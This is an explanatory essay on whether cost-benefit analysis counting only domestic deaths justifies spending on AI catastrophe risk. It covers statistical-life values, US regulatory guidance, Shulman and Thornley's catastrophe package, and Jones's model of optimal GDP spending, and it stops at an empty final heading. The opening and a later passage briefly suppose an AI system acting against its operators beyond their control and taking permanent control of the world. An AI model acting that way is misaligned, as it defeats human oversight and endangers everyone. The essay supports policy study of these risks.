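# Does counting only a country's own deaths already justify costly measures against AI catastrophe?

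## How a country values protection from a global catastrophe

Some AI researchers, and now several governments, take seriously the possibility that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. An AI system might act against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop, or people might use AI to design a biological weapon. In the worst case, such a catastrophe could kill everyone. Economists use the word mitigation for any measure that lowers the probability or the harm of such an event, from research grants to legal limits on what companies may build. All of these measures cost something, so a government considering them has to decide the most it is willing to pay.

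The standard tool for decisions like this is cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's costs and benefits in money. US agencies have analyzed their major regulations this way for more than 40 years, and Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, traces the current requirement to a 1993 executive order by President Clinton.

Analysts must first decide whose costs and benefits to count. A domestic-only analysis counts effects on the country's own residents and leaves out effects on foreigners. For most regulations, such as a rule about car brakes in Ohio, the choice hardly matters because few of the effects fall on foreigners. It seems to matter far more for a global catastrophe. About 340 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, roughly 4%, live in the United States, so a domestic-only count of human extinction leaves out about 96% of the deaths, which might seem to eliminate the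 case for expensive prevention.

But the 4% that remains is 340 million deaths, and US agencies value preventing one expected death at $10 million or more. At that rate, preventing them all would be worth at least $3.4 quadrillion, over a hundred times what the US economy produces in a year. A policy that slightly reduced the probability of such a loss could therefore be worth hundreds of billions of dollars to Americans alone. This conclusion depends on the numbers used and on whether it makes sense to multiply them at all.

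### What a statistical life is

The ten million dollars is a value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total a population would pay for many small cuts in the risk of death that together prevent one expected death. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying. On average one of them will die, and nobody knows which. If each would pay $1,000 to remove the risk, the group's VSL is 10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million. Dividing one person's payment by that person's risk gives the same answer: $1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million.

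The VSL measures the rate at which people trade money against small risks. It is based on willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a risk. The name misleads people, because the VSL is not the price of a particular person's life, and nobody in the group has offered to die for $10 million. Economists disagree about whether the rate still applies when the risk is large and everyone shares it.

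People rarely buy safety by the unit, so economists infer how much they would pay for it from other choices. *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) describes the main method, which compares the pay of workers in more and less dangerous jobs while holding other features of the job constant. It puts the average American worker's annual risk of death on the job at about 1 in 25,000 and the extra pay for bearing that risk at about $360 a year, or $9 million per expected death. Other studies look at seatbelt use, the prices of safer used cars, or house prices near environmental hazards. Where wage data are unreliable, as in the United Kingdom, officials rely more on surveys that ask people what they would pay.

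VSLs vary widely around the average. Viscusi reports VSLs far below $9 million for workers in high-risk jobs and $20 million or more for those in safer ones. Richer people pay more for safety, which is also why estimates for poorer countries are lower. US agencies generally apply one average to everyone in the country.

The value assigned to a life can by itself decide whether a policy is approved. In 1982 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed a rule on informing workers about hazards. The agency thought lives too sacred to price, so it counted only the lost earnings and medical bills avoided by preventing each death. Costs exceeded benefits, and the White House budget office rejected the rule. The government brought in Viscusi to settle the dispute. He accepted all the budget office's other assumptions but used a VSL of $3 million, roughly ten times the agency's figure.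 Benefits then exceeded costs, and the Reagan administration approved the rule.

The agencies' figures have risen since then. The most recent is from the Department of Transportation (DOT), which uses $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021; web page updated March 2026). DOT raises the figure each year with prices and real incomes. The same page gives $9.1 million for 2012 and $10.2 million for 2017, so the $10 million figure common in writing on catastrophic risk is about what DOT used in 2016 or 2017.

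The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses a figure close to DOT's, with a central value of roughly $13 million in its 2024 schedule. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long recommended $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which is nearly $12 million in 2025 prices after adjusting only for inflation. In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, however, the EPA announced that it would stop putting dollar values on the health benefits of cleaner air while it considered other techniques, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). The agency stopped applying a VSL in that area of its work but did not adopt a lower one.

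A round $10 million is therefore slightly low by current American practice. Using DOT's $14.2 million instead would raise every benefit below by 42%.

### The benefit formula

Going from one person's risk to a national total takes five inputs:

> benefit = risk reduction × death fraction × population × VSL ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

Risk reduction is the fall in the probability of catastrophe that the policy causes, in percentage points. The death fraction is the share of the country's population that the catastrophe would kill, which is 1 for extinction. Their product is the fall in an average resident's chance of dying. Multiplying that by population gives the expected number of deaths prevented, and multiplying again by the VSL gives their value in money. The last term converts that value to present terms. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce future costs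 and benefits to compare them with present ones, and "years" is the number of years until the prevented deaths would have occurred.

A policy that lowers the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, prevents 340 million ÷ 10,000 = 34,000 expected American deaths. At $10 million each, the benefit is $340 billion. This sets the years to zero, so there is no discounting. If the catastrophe would kill only a tenth of Americans, the death fraction is 0.1 and the benefit falls to $34 billion.

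The formula doesn't account for the fact that a real programme would lower the risk by different amounts in different years. A careful analyst would calculate each year separately and add the results. The formula also holds the VSL fixed, although agencies raise theirs as incomes grow, so it somewhat understates the value of preventing deaths decades from now.

The hardest input to estimate is the risk reduction. Nobody has watched a hundred AI catastrophes and counted how many a given safety programme averted. It often helps to turn the formula round and look for the smallest risk reduction at which a policy's benefits equal its cost, the break-even risk reduction. Set the benefit equal to the cost and solve:

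> break-even risk reduction = cost × (1 + discount rate)^years ÷ (death fraction × population × VSL)

For a policy that costs $100 billion today against an imminent risk of extinction, this is $100 billion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion, or about 0.003 percentage points. That is 1 chance in 34,000. Anyone who thinks the policy would lower the risk by more than that should conclude that it passes. (The $400 billion US programme that features in the best-known calculation of this kind needs four times as much.)

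The break-even figure also gives the benefit-cost ratio, which is benefits divided by costs and must exceed 1 for a policy to pass. Because the benefit rises in proportion to the risk reduction, the ratio equals the expected risk reduction divided by the break-even figure. Someone who expects the $100 billion to reduce the risk by 0.03 percentage points, ten times the break-even figure, gets a ratio of about 10. Viscusi did a similar calculation for a car recall that General Motors assessed in 2007 but did not carry out at the time. The company had estimated that the recall would cost about $100 million, and it later attributed 124 deaths to the defect. At DOT's VSL of the time, $9.2 million, preventing those deaths would have been worth $1.14 billion, a ratio of about 11, though this calculation uses deaths counted afterward rather than an expected risk reduction.

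### Why the number of foreign victims drops out

The formula does not include world population because of what the VSL measures. Viscusi describes the underlying studies as focused on "individual preferences for personal risks", and a person's own risk of dying does not rise because others face it too.

Two hypothetical disasters are equally likely. One would kill every American and nobody else, and the other would kill every human being. A policy that lowers the probability of either by 0.01 percentage points reduces each American's chance of dying by 1 in 10,000. At a VSL of $10 million, that reduction is worth $1,000 to each American, as it was to each of the 10,000 people above, so the domestic total is 340 million × $1,000 = $340 billion in both cases. The 7.9 billion extra deaths in the second disaster would greatly raise a global total but not change the domestic one.

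So a government that would pay a given sum to protect its residents from a purely national danger has the same domestic reason to pay that sum against a global danger that is equally likely and equally deadly to them. This reasoning doesn't depend on goodwill towards foreigners. The analysis excludes both what Americans would pay to spare people abroad and the loss of future generations if humanity went extinct.

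Leaving foreigners out does make the test harder to pass, because the policy's whole cost now has to be covered by the benefits to one country's residents. This is where population comes in. Much of the spending on AI risk is a fixed cost. A method for keeping an AI system under control costs the same to discover whether 3 million people or 300 million benefit from it. Divide the cost by the population and the break-even formula becomes:

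> break-even risk reduction = cost per resident × (1 + discount rate)^years ÷ (death fraction × VSL)

The table applies this to a $100 billion programme against imminent extinction in three imaginary countries, all with a VSL of $10 million.

| Residents | Cost per resident | Break-even risk reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 340 million | $290 | 0.003 |
| 34 million | $2,900 | 0.03 |
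| 3.4 million | $29,000 | 0.3 |

Each resident gains the same amount of safety in every row, but each resident of the smallest country pays a hundred times as much for it as in the largest. If the cost instead grew in proportion to population, as it would for a stockpile of one protective mask per resident, the cost per resident would stay the same and the size of the country would not matter. Real countries also differ in their VSLs, which tend to be lower where people are poorer.

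### What US guidance requires now

The United States currently instructs its agencies to take roughly the domestic view when they analyse regulations. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues these instructions in Circular A-4. Under the September 2003 version, analysts focus on costs and benefits to US citizens and residents and report any effects abroad separately. They calculate results at two discount rates: 3%, which approximates how consumers trade present against future consumption, and 7%, which approximates the pre-tax return on private investment.

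OMB replaced that version in November 2023. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025) explain in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that the new text had agencies take a global view in some cases, generally with a supplementary analysis of effects on US citizens and residents, and set a default rate of 2%. Robinson dates its rescission to January 2025 and Febrizio and colleagues to February because it happened in two steps. The president's order of 31 January, the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 one. OMB did so in a memorandum that the White House list of OMB memoranda dates to 12 February.

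That list runs to late June 2026 and shows no further replacement of Circular A-4. The broader requirement to do cost-benefit analysis also appears to remain in force. Speck (2026), in *Leiserson & Bryant*, summarised a proposal in November 2026 to exempt tax and transfer rules from the White House requirement, which would be pointless if the requirement had gone. Circular A-4 covers regulations, so it would apply to a rule limiting AI development. Direct spending, such as funding for safety research, comes under a companion document, Circular A-94. Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, brought back the 1992 version of that document in April 2025.

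Even so, an agency might not do this calculation for AI. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (Clark, 2025), an OMB memorandum of May 2025, tells agencies to avoid putting money values on greenhouse gas emissions where the law allows, on the ground that the uncertainties are too great. For the few cases where agencies still have to value emissions, it refers them to the 2003 circular on domestic effects and discount rates. The memorandum covers only greenhouse gases, but an official could apply the same reasoning to AI, where the probabilities are if anything harder to estimate, and decline to calculate expected losses at all.

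For an analyst who does follow the 2003 circular, the choice of discount rate matters more the further off the danger is. Suppose the $100 billion programme is paid for today and prevents deaths 20 years from now. The break-even risk reduction for the United States rises from 0.003 percentage points to about 0.005 at a 3% rate and about 0.011 at 7%. It would have been 0.004 at the 2% rate in the rescinded version.

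## A worked US calculation for a package of measures

The $400 billion programme mentioned earlier is a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. Shulman and Thornley estimate in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that over ten years it would prevent American deaths worth at least $646 billion. The benefit-cost ratio is about 1.6, so the package passes a cost-benefit test that counts only American deaths. But nearly all of the money would go on pandemics, and at most $10 billion would go on AI. Shulman and Thornley don't calculate whether the AI part would pass on its own, although their figures make it possible.

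Shulman and Thornley wrote the chapter partly for longtermists, people who want to make sure that humanity's long-term future goes well. Longtermists often argue that extinction would be terrible mainly because an enormous number of future people would never live. Shulman and Thornley think a government could not base its policy on this argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now in return for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. They set out to show that a government could ignore future generations entirely and still have reason to spend far more than it does on reducing the risk.

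### Earlier attempts

RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) gives a good example of a longtermist calculation that justifies unreasonable spending. If every present and future human life is valued at only $50,000, extinction would cost $150 quintillion. The writer Bryan Walsh calculates that this would justify spending up to $750 trillion a year to prevent a cataclysmic asteroid strike, more than nine times the world's annual economic output.

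Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, got smaller numbers in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), but the value he put on a life depended on the disaster. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, gives the figures. For an asteroid large enough to kill everyone, Posner took 6 billion deaths, doubled them to allow for people who would never be born, and valued each at $50,000, for a total of $600 trillion. For a smaller and likelier asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, he used $2 million a life and got $3 quadrillion, five times his figure for extinction.

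This odd result comes from Posner's rule of cutting the value of a life a hundredfold when the probability of death is below one in a million. Parson finds none of Posner's reasons for this rule persuasive. With a fixed VSL, the amount people pay to avoid a risk already falls in proportion to the risk, so Posner's cut discounts small risks a second time.

One of Posner's examples covered only the United States. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, a report on his talk about the book, describes an imagined terrorist plague that kills 100 million people there. Posner valued each life at $7 million. According to The Harvard Crimson, this was also the median American estimate in a 2003 paper by Viscusi and Joseph Aldy. He added $300 trillion for pain and suffering, which brought the loss to $1 quadrillion. The federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent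 such an attack. Dividing the spending by the loss gives an implied yearly probability of 1 in 500,000. Posner argued that the true probability was much higher, so the government was spending too little.

That method compares the spending with the whole danger, but it should count only the part that the spending removes. As Parson points out, if no available measure can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on it is zero, however terrible the risk is. The break-even risk reduction avoids this mistake.

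In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing extinction-level asteroid impacts, counting the value of all future lives. He also made a more modest argument that didn't need them, using conventional VSLs rather than a special price for extinction. RealClearScience quotes his conclusion that "traditional statistical life valuations" would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence, even if humanity would die out within a generation anyway.

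Shulman and Thornley cite Posner as a precedent. Their one objection to Matheny's paper is that it includes future generations when measuring cost-effectiveness, then compares the result with the thresholds governments use for ordinary policies. If governments funded everything that passed this test, they would spend more than most of their citizens would accept.

### What the money would buy

Most of the package addresses biological threats. In its 2023 budget, the Biden administration requested $88.2 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness, including better protective equipment and prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics. Shulman and Thornley suppose that another five years would cost the same, for a total of $176.4 billion. They add a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a proposed network that would monitor waterways and wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens.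 It would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run, or $122.4 billion over the decade. They also include $80 million a year for the body that implements the Biological Weapons Convention.

The nuclear measures are mostly diplomatic or military decisions, such as taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert, and the authors think they are unlikely to cost more than $10 billion. For AI, they propose funding research on how to make powerful systems do what people intend (alignment), research on what happens inside those systems (interpretability), and work on the norms, policies and institutions that govern AI. They say this "might cost up to $10 billion as well".

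The items add up to $319.6 billion. The paper describes the package as costing less than $400 billion and uses $400 billion in the test.

### From risk reduction to dollars

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their calculation then follows the formula from the previous section:

1. They assume that the package lowers the probability of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000.
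2. They expect world population to stay below 9 billion, so a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people kills at least 5/9 of everyone. They assume that Americans face the same risk as everyone else, which makes the death fraction 5/9.
3. Multiplying 0.1 percentage points by 5/9 gives the fall in each American's risk of death, about 0.055 percentage points, or 1 in 1,800.
4. Multiplying that by 330 million Americans gives 181,500 expected deaths prevented.
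5. At a VSL of $7 million, preventing those deaths would be worth $1.27 trillion if the whole benefit came this year.
6. They assume that it comes ten years from now and discount it at 7% a year. Dividing $1.27 trillion by 1.07^10, which is about 1.97, gives $646 billion.

The package would cost about $1,200 per American, and the extra safety would be worth about $1,960 to each.

The break-even risk reduction is 0.1 × 400 ÷ 646, or about 0.062 percentage points (1 chance in 1,600). This and the other break-even figures in this section are calculated from the authors' numbers, but the authors do not report them. The previous section's simpler assumptions gave 0.012 points for a $400 billion programme. The break-even reduction here is about five times larger because some people survive the catastrophe, the VSL is $7 million instead of $10 million, and the benefit is ten years away.

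### How far the result moves

Some of the Americans whom the package would save in 2035 haven't been born yet, and the $646 billion includes the value of their lives. Shulman and Thornley calculate that Americans alive in 2025 would receive about 80% of the American life-years saved. That share is worth $517 billion, which is still more than the package costs. Americans alive in 2025 would make up an even larger share of the people saved, because those born later would be under about ten in 2035 and would have unusually many years left to live.

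The paper also makes the case with less cautious inputs. It treats 0.5 percentage points as a better estimate of the risk reduction than 0.1, and reports a ratio of over 5. That understates the ratio, which would be about 8 because the benefit would be five times $646 billion, or $3.2 trillion. If the VSL also rises to $11.8 million, the Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, and the discount rate falls to 3%, the benefit reaches $8.05 trillion and the ratio exceeds 20.

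The table shows these changes separately. The row with a 0.1-point reduction, the higher VSL and the lower discount rate was added to their variants.

| Inputs | Benefit | Benefit-cost ratio at $400 billion | Break-even risk reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main calculation: 0.1 points, $7 million VSL, 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 | 0.062 |
| Same, but only Americans alive today count | $517 billion | 1.3 | 0.077 |
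| 0.1 points, $11.8 million VSL, 3% | $1.6 trillion | 4.0 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 points, $7 million VSL, 7% | $3.2 trillion | 8.1 | 0.062 |
| 0.5 points, $11.8 million VSL, 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 | 0.025 |

Raising the ratio from 1.6 to 20 takes a factor of about 12.5. The higher VSL and the lower discount rate, both published by agencies, together supply a factor of 2.5. The remaining factor of 5 comes entirely from the authors' opinion that the package would work five times as well as the main calculation assumes.

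### Which assumptions are cautious

Several inputs are deliberately unfavourable to the package. The $7 million VSL is at the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021. The 7% discount rate is the higher of the two in Circular A-4. Rounding the cost up to $400 billion adds a quarter to the itemised total.

Shulman and Thornley are also cautious about timing, counting the full cost on the first day and the benefit only at the end of the tenth year. A real programme would spend the money gradually, and some of the protection would come sooner. If the costs and the risk reduction both came in equal yearly amounts, discounting would shrink them by the same proportion, and the ratio of benefit to cost would be $1.27 trillion ÷ $400 billion, or 3.2, at any discount rate.

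They leave out some benefits. The package would also lower the risk of disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people, and they argue that the pandemic measures would be worth their cost against outbreaks like COVID-19 alone. They also suggest that deaths from nuclear winter and engineered plagues warrant a higher VSL than accidental deaths because they are worse ways to die, as agencies have sometimes recommended for cancer. The main calculation includes no such premium. It also excludes any reduction in risk after the decade ends, which could matter a good deal for research whose results last.

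Shulman and Thornley argue for the 0.1-point risk reduction, which they call "a low bar", with a thought experiment rather than a model or evidence about the individual measures. They ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds that differ in whatever we are uncertain about, in proportion to the evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This explains what the number means but gives little reason to believe it, and they acknowledge that a full defence would need more detail than the chapter has room for.

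They base their estimate of the danger on the philosopher Toby Ord's figures for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity's long-term potential) from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. Combining these as independent risks gives 17% for the century. If the risk is the same in every decade, that is about 1.85% per decade, and the average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points would remove about one-eighteenth of the decade's risk. Someone who thinks the decade's total risk is only 0.05% can't accept the 0.1-point figure, because the package can't remove more risk than there is.

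The benefit formula uses only the reduction in risk, not the 1.85% itself, which is fortunate because that figure has problems. Shulman and Thornley note that the greatest danger from AI and engineered pandemics may be more than ten years off, which would make this decade safer than average. They also treat Ord's 10% for AI as the probability of an event that kills at least 5 billion people. But an AI system could take permanent control of the world and leave most people alive. That would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, but preventing it would add little or nothing to a benefit measured in American deaths avoided.

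The assumption that everyone faces the same risk isn't cautious either, because it could overstate or understate the risk to Americans. In a nuclear war, Americans would be more likely than most people to be bombed, but they might be better placed than most to survive a famine afterwards.

The cautious inputs leave some room for error. With the $11.8 million VSL and 3% discounting, the package would still pass the cost-benefit test if the measures reduced risk by only a quarter of the assumed 0.1 points. It would not pass for someone who thinks the measures would achieve almost nothing.

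### The AI part on its own

The headline result is for a package in which about 94% of the itemised cost is for biological threats and about 3% is for AI safety and governance. A government could accept the whole calculation and still learn very little about whether to spend money on AI, because a package can pass a cost-benefit test even when some of its parts would fail it. The pandemic measures might provide all the benefit, in which case the AI money would be wasted. Or $10 billion of AI research might provide enough benefit to justify the whole package, even if $300 billion of pandemic spending were ineffective.

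Since every dollar has to meet the same test, the authors' cautious inputs give a break-even figure for each part.

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years | Break-even risk reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness in the 2023 budget, extended to ten years | $176.4 billion | 0.027 |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory | $122.4 billion | 0.019 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion | 0.0001 |
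| Nuclear measures | up to $10 billion | 0.0015 |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion | 0.0015 |
| All items | $319.6 billion | 0.049 |
| Package as rounded up by the authors | $400 billion | 0.062 |

The AI spending would cost each American $3 a year for ten years. To pay for itself, it has to lower the probability of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 chance in 65,000. With the $11.8 million VSL and 3% discounting, the required reduction falls to about 0.0006 points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone rather than 5/9 of the population, the cautious figure of 0.0015 points falls to about 0.0009.

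This looks like an easy test given the AI risk estimates that Shulman and Thornley use. Ord's 10% for the century is about 1% for an average decade, so the $10 billion would have to remove only about one part in 700 of the risk, or one part in 70 for someone who thinks the risk is a tenth as large. The test is much harder for the biological measures, which cost nearly $300 billion. Ord's 3% for engineered pandemics is only about 0.3% per decade, and the measures would have to remove about 15% of that. This somewhat overstates the share they would need to remove, because Shulman and Thornley think the risk of a pandemic that kills 5 billion people is higher than Ord's figure, which covers only pandemics from which humanity never recovers. Even so, AI makes up more than half of the total risk in these estimates and receives 3% of the money.

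So on the paper's own assumptions, the case for the AI part is much stronger than the case for the whole package, but it still depends on a guess. Unlike the cost of the observatory, the $10 billion has no breakdown or source, and the chapter doesn't estimate what AI safety research achieves per dollar. The low break-even figure wouldn't justify the spending if the research achieved nothing.

The effect of the first billion dollars is also a poor guide to the effect of the tenth. Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, based on an estimate for 2020, so the package would have multiplied it at least tenfold. They expect the benefits of extra spending to fall steeply, partly because measures against the same danger overlap. In their illustration, a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and a 10%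 chance that such an outbreak ends in catastrophe make a 1% risk overall. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point for the same money. AI research probably overlaps little with wastewater monitoring, but one AI safety project may well overlap with another.

The $10 billion is at the cheap end of what a government might spend on AI safety, since it pays for research and policy work and not for limits on development. Shulman and Thornley treat very cautious regulation of technology as an example of the burdens that a strongly longtermist government might impose on people alive today, who could miss out on cures for diseases as a result. At the rates in their main calculation, a measure that cost Americans $1 trillion would have to lower the risk by about 0.15 percentage points, a hundred times the reduction needed to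 justify the research budget. They accept that a $1 trillion measure that lowered the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone, though a group of countries that split the bill could find it worthwhile.

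## A model of how much of GDP to spend on AI risk

Testing a single package of measures can show whether it is worth funding, but not whether spending twice or half as much would be better. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates the best amount. His central estimate is that Americans should spend 15.8% of GDP on mitigation every year for ten years. He bases this on the value Americans put on their own lives and gives no weight to future generations.

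That answer has a serious problem, because Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls but only one year's spending when he calculates the cost. With the years matched, the same inputs justify spending nothing, although the higher risk estimates he cites would still justify spending a great deal. Jones does not report the matched figures below, which come from putting his inputs through his equations.

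### Two shortcuts

Jones starts with COVID-19, which killed 1.3 million Americans, a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. People cut back so much on normal activity that the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP. If a country gives up that much GDP to reduce a danger of that size, he argues, it could be worth spending a similar amount on AI, which many experts think is at least as dangerous. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

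The comparison is loose, as Jones admits. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to lose. In an earlier model by Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, society was willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44% of people.

Measures against the pandemic also differ from measures against AI catastrophe in whom they protect. As Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, and a government that paid for a vaccine could give it to its own citizens first. A country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everyone, which doesn't make its own citizens any less safe but gives other countries a reason to let the United States pay.

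Jones's other shortcut uses the VSL. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 a person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000. The payment protects decades of remaining life, so Jones spreads it over the years before the danger arrives. This works out to about 6% of GDP a year over 20 years, or about 12% a year over ten.

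These percentages are upper limits because they give the value of removing the whole 1% risk. If the money removed only half of the risk, the maximum worth spending would also halve. Jones built the model to account for spending that removes only part of the risk.

### The trade-off in the model

One representative person stands for the whole population. In each period this person has an income y and divides it between consumption, c, and mitigation, x. Extinction can happen only once, at the end of the first period, and its probability is δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

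> u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the utility, or satisfaction, the person gets from consuming c. V is the utility of the rest of life after the danger has passed, and β is a discount factor slightly below 1 that converts V to its present value.

More mitigation is worth buying until the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in safety. Economists call this the first-order condition:

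> u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the utility of one more dollar of consumption. On the right, −δ′(x) is the fall in the probability of extinction from one more dollar of mitigation. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing them by c × u′(c) gives a more useful version:

> s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

- s is the share of income spent on mitigation, so s ÷ (1 − s) is mitigation divided by consumption.
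- η is the effectiveness of spending: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.
- δ is the probability of extinction at the chosen level of spending.
- v is the value of the person's remaining life divided by consumption, or βV ÷ (c × u′(c)).

Jones first puts rough numbers into this equation. He guesses that η is at least 0.01. At 0.01, spending 1% more would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. He assumes the risk is 1%. A life worth $10 million is worth about 180 times average American consumption, which was $56,000 in 2023. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so s is about 1.8%.

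The same example comes to $1,000 a person (0.01 × $100,000). Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, presents this calculation in his slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (Lashkari), and marks the step with two question marks. In dollars, it is clear that 1.8% is a share of one year's consumption. The example supports paying $1,000 once, whereas paying it every year for a decade would cost $10,000.

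### From the equation to 15.8%

To get beyond rough numbers, Jones has to specify how the risk responds to money. He assumes that it falls quickly at first and then levels off:

> δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αNx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of that risk, so the risk never falls below (1 − φ) × δ₀. Each of N people spends x, and α sets how fast the removable part shrinks as spending rises.

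α is hard to intuit, so Jones replaces it with ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent an entire year's GDP on mitigation. If the period lasts T years, αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ).

In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, and both φ and ξ are one half. Spending a year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and unlimited spending would lower it to 0.5%. The danger arrives after ten years, when a 40-year-old with 40 years left would have 30, so Jones reduces the value of that person's life from $10 million to $7.5 million. Discounted at about 1% a year, that value equals roughly 120 years of consumption. The model treats consumption as equal to GDP.

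Jones solved the model for these inputs and then changed them one at a time.

| Inputs | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
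| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best amount to spend is above 5% of GDP in every row. It can fall when mitigation is more effective, as it does when spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, because the country then needs less money to get most of the available safety.

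Every row except the last counts only living residents. The last row adds a future generation as large as the present population and values each of its members at twice the remaining life of an average American today, which triples V.

Gilson (2026), in an interview with Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year, so 15.8% would be about $4.9 trillion. According to Lashkari's slides, all US investment in AI is about 1% of GDP.

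### When the best amount is zero

The first dollar of mitigation is the most effective in this model, because each further dollar has less removable risk to work on. If the first dollar isn't worth spending, none is. At zero spending the curve falls at a rate of αN × φ × δ₀, so the first-order condition gives this rule for spending nothing:

> αN × φ × δ₀ × (βV ÷ u′(y)) < 1

Jones simplifies the rule by replacing αN with ξ × T, which is close when ξ is small. The remaining terms are the willingness to pay to get rid of all the removable risk. In the baseline this is 0.5% × 120, or 0.6 years of GDP, and the rule becomes:

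> ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1

The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so Jones concludes that the country should spend. If money could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, or if ξ were a fifth as large, the product would fall to 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. An initial risk of 0.1% would lower the product to 0.3.

Without the simplification, the baseline product is about 4.2. If only one input changes, optimal spending falls to zero when the initial risk is below about 0.24%, when money can remove less than 12% of the risk, when a year's GDP removes less than 15% of the removable part, or when the value of a life is below about $2.4 million.

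The best amount to spend drops quickly near these limits. It is 5.9% of GDP when money can remove 20% of the risk, but zero when money can remove only 11%. A government could easily be past one of these limits, where the best amount is zero, without knowing it.

### Ten million draws

Jones accounts for the uncertainty by drawing 10 million random sets of inputs and solving the model for each. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and the fraction removed by spending a year's GDP from 0% to 99%. The value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. Every value within a range was equally likely.

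| Simulation | Average best share of GDP | Draws with at least 1% of GDP | Draws with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 8.1% | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| One future generation also counts | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
| Initial risk from 0% to 10% | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

In the main version, recommended spending is almost always either zero or very large. It falls between zero and 1% of GDP in fewer than 2% of the draws.

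Jones chose these ranges himself, and those for risk and effectiveness are not based on measurements. The 65.1% is therefore the share of his chosen combinations that favour heavy spending, not the probability that heavy spending is right. Raising the top of the risk range from 2% to 10% cuts the share of zeros from a third to an eighth, and lowering it to 0.2% would increase that share.

The 8.1% figure averages the best amounts for 10 million sets of inputs, each treated as known. A real government has to choose one amount before it knows the inputs, so the average isn't quite a recommendation either. For the same reason, the results of zero are less damaging to the case for spending than they look. A programme with a one-in-three chance of being useless can still be a good bet if it would do enough in the other cases.

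### Matching the years

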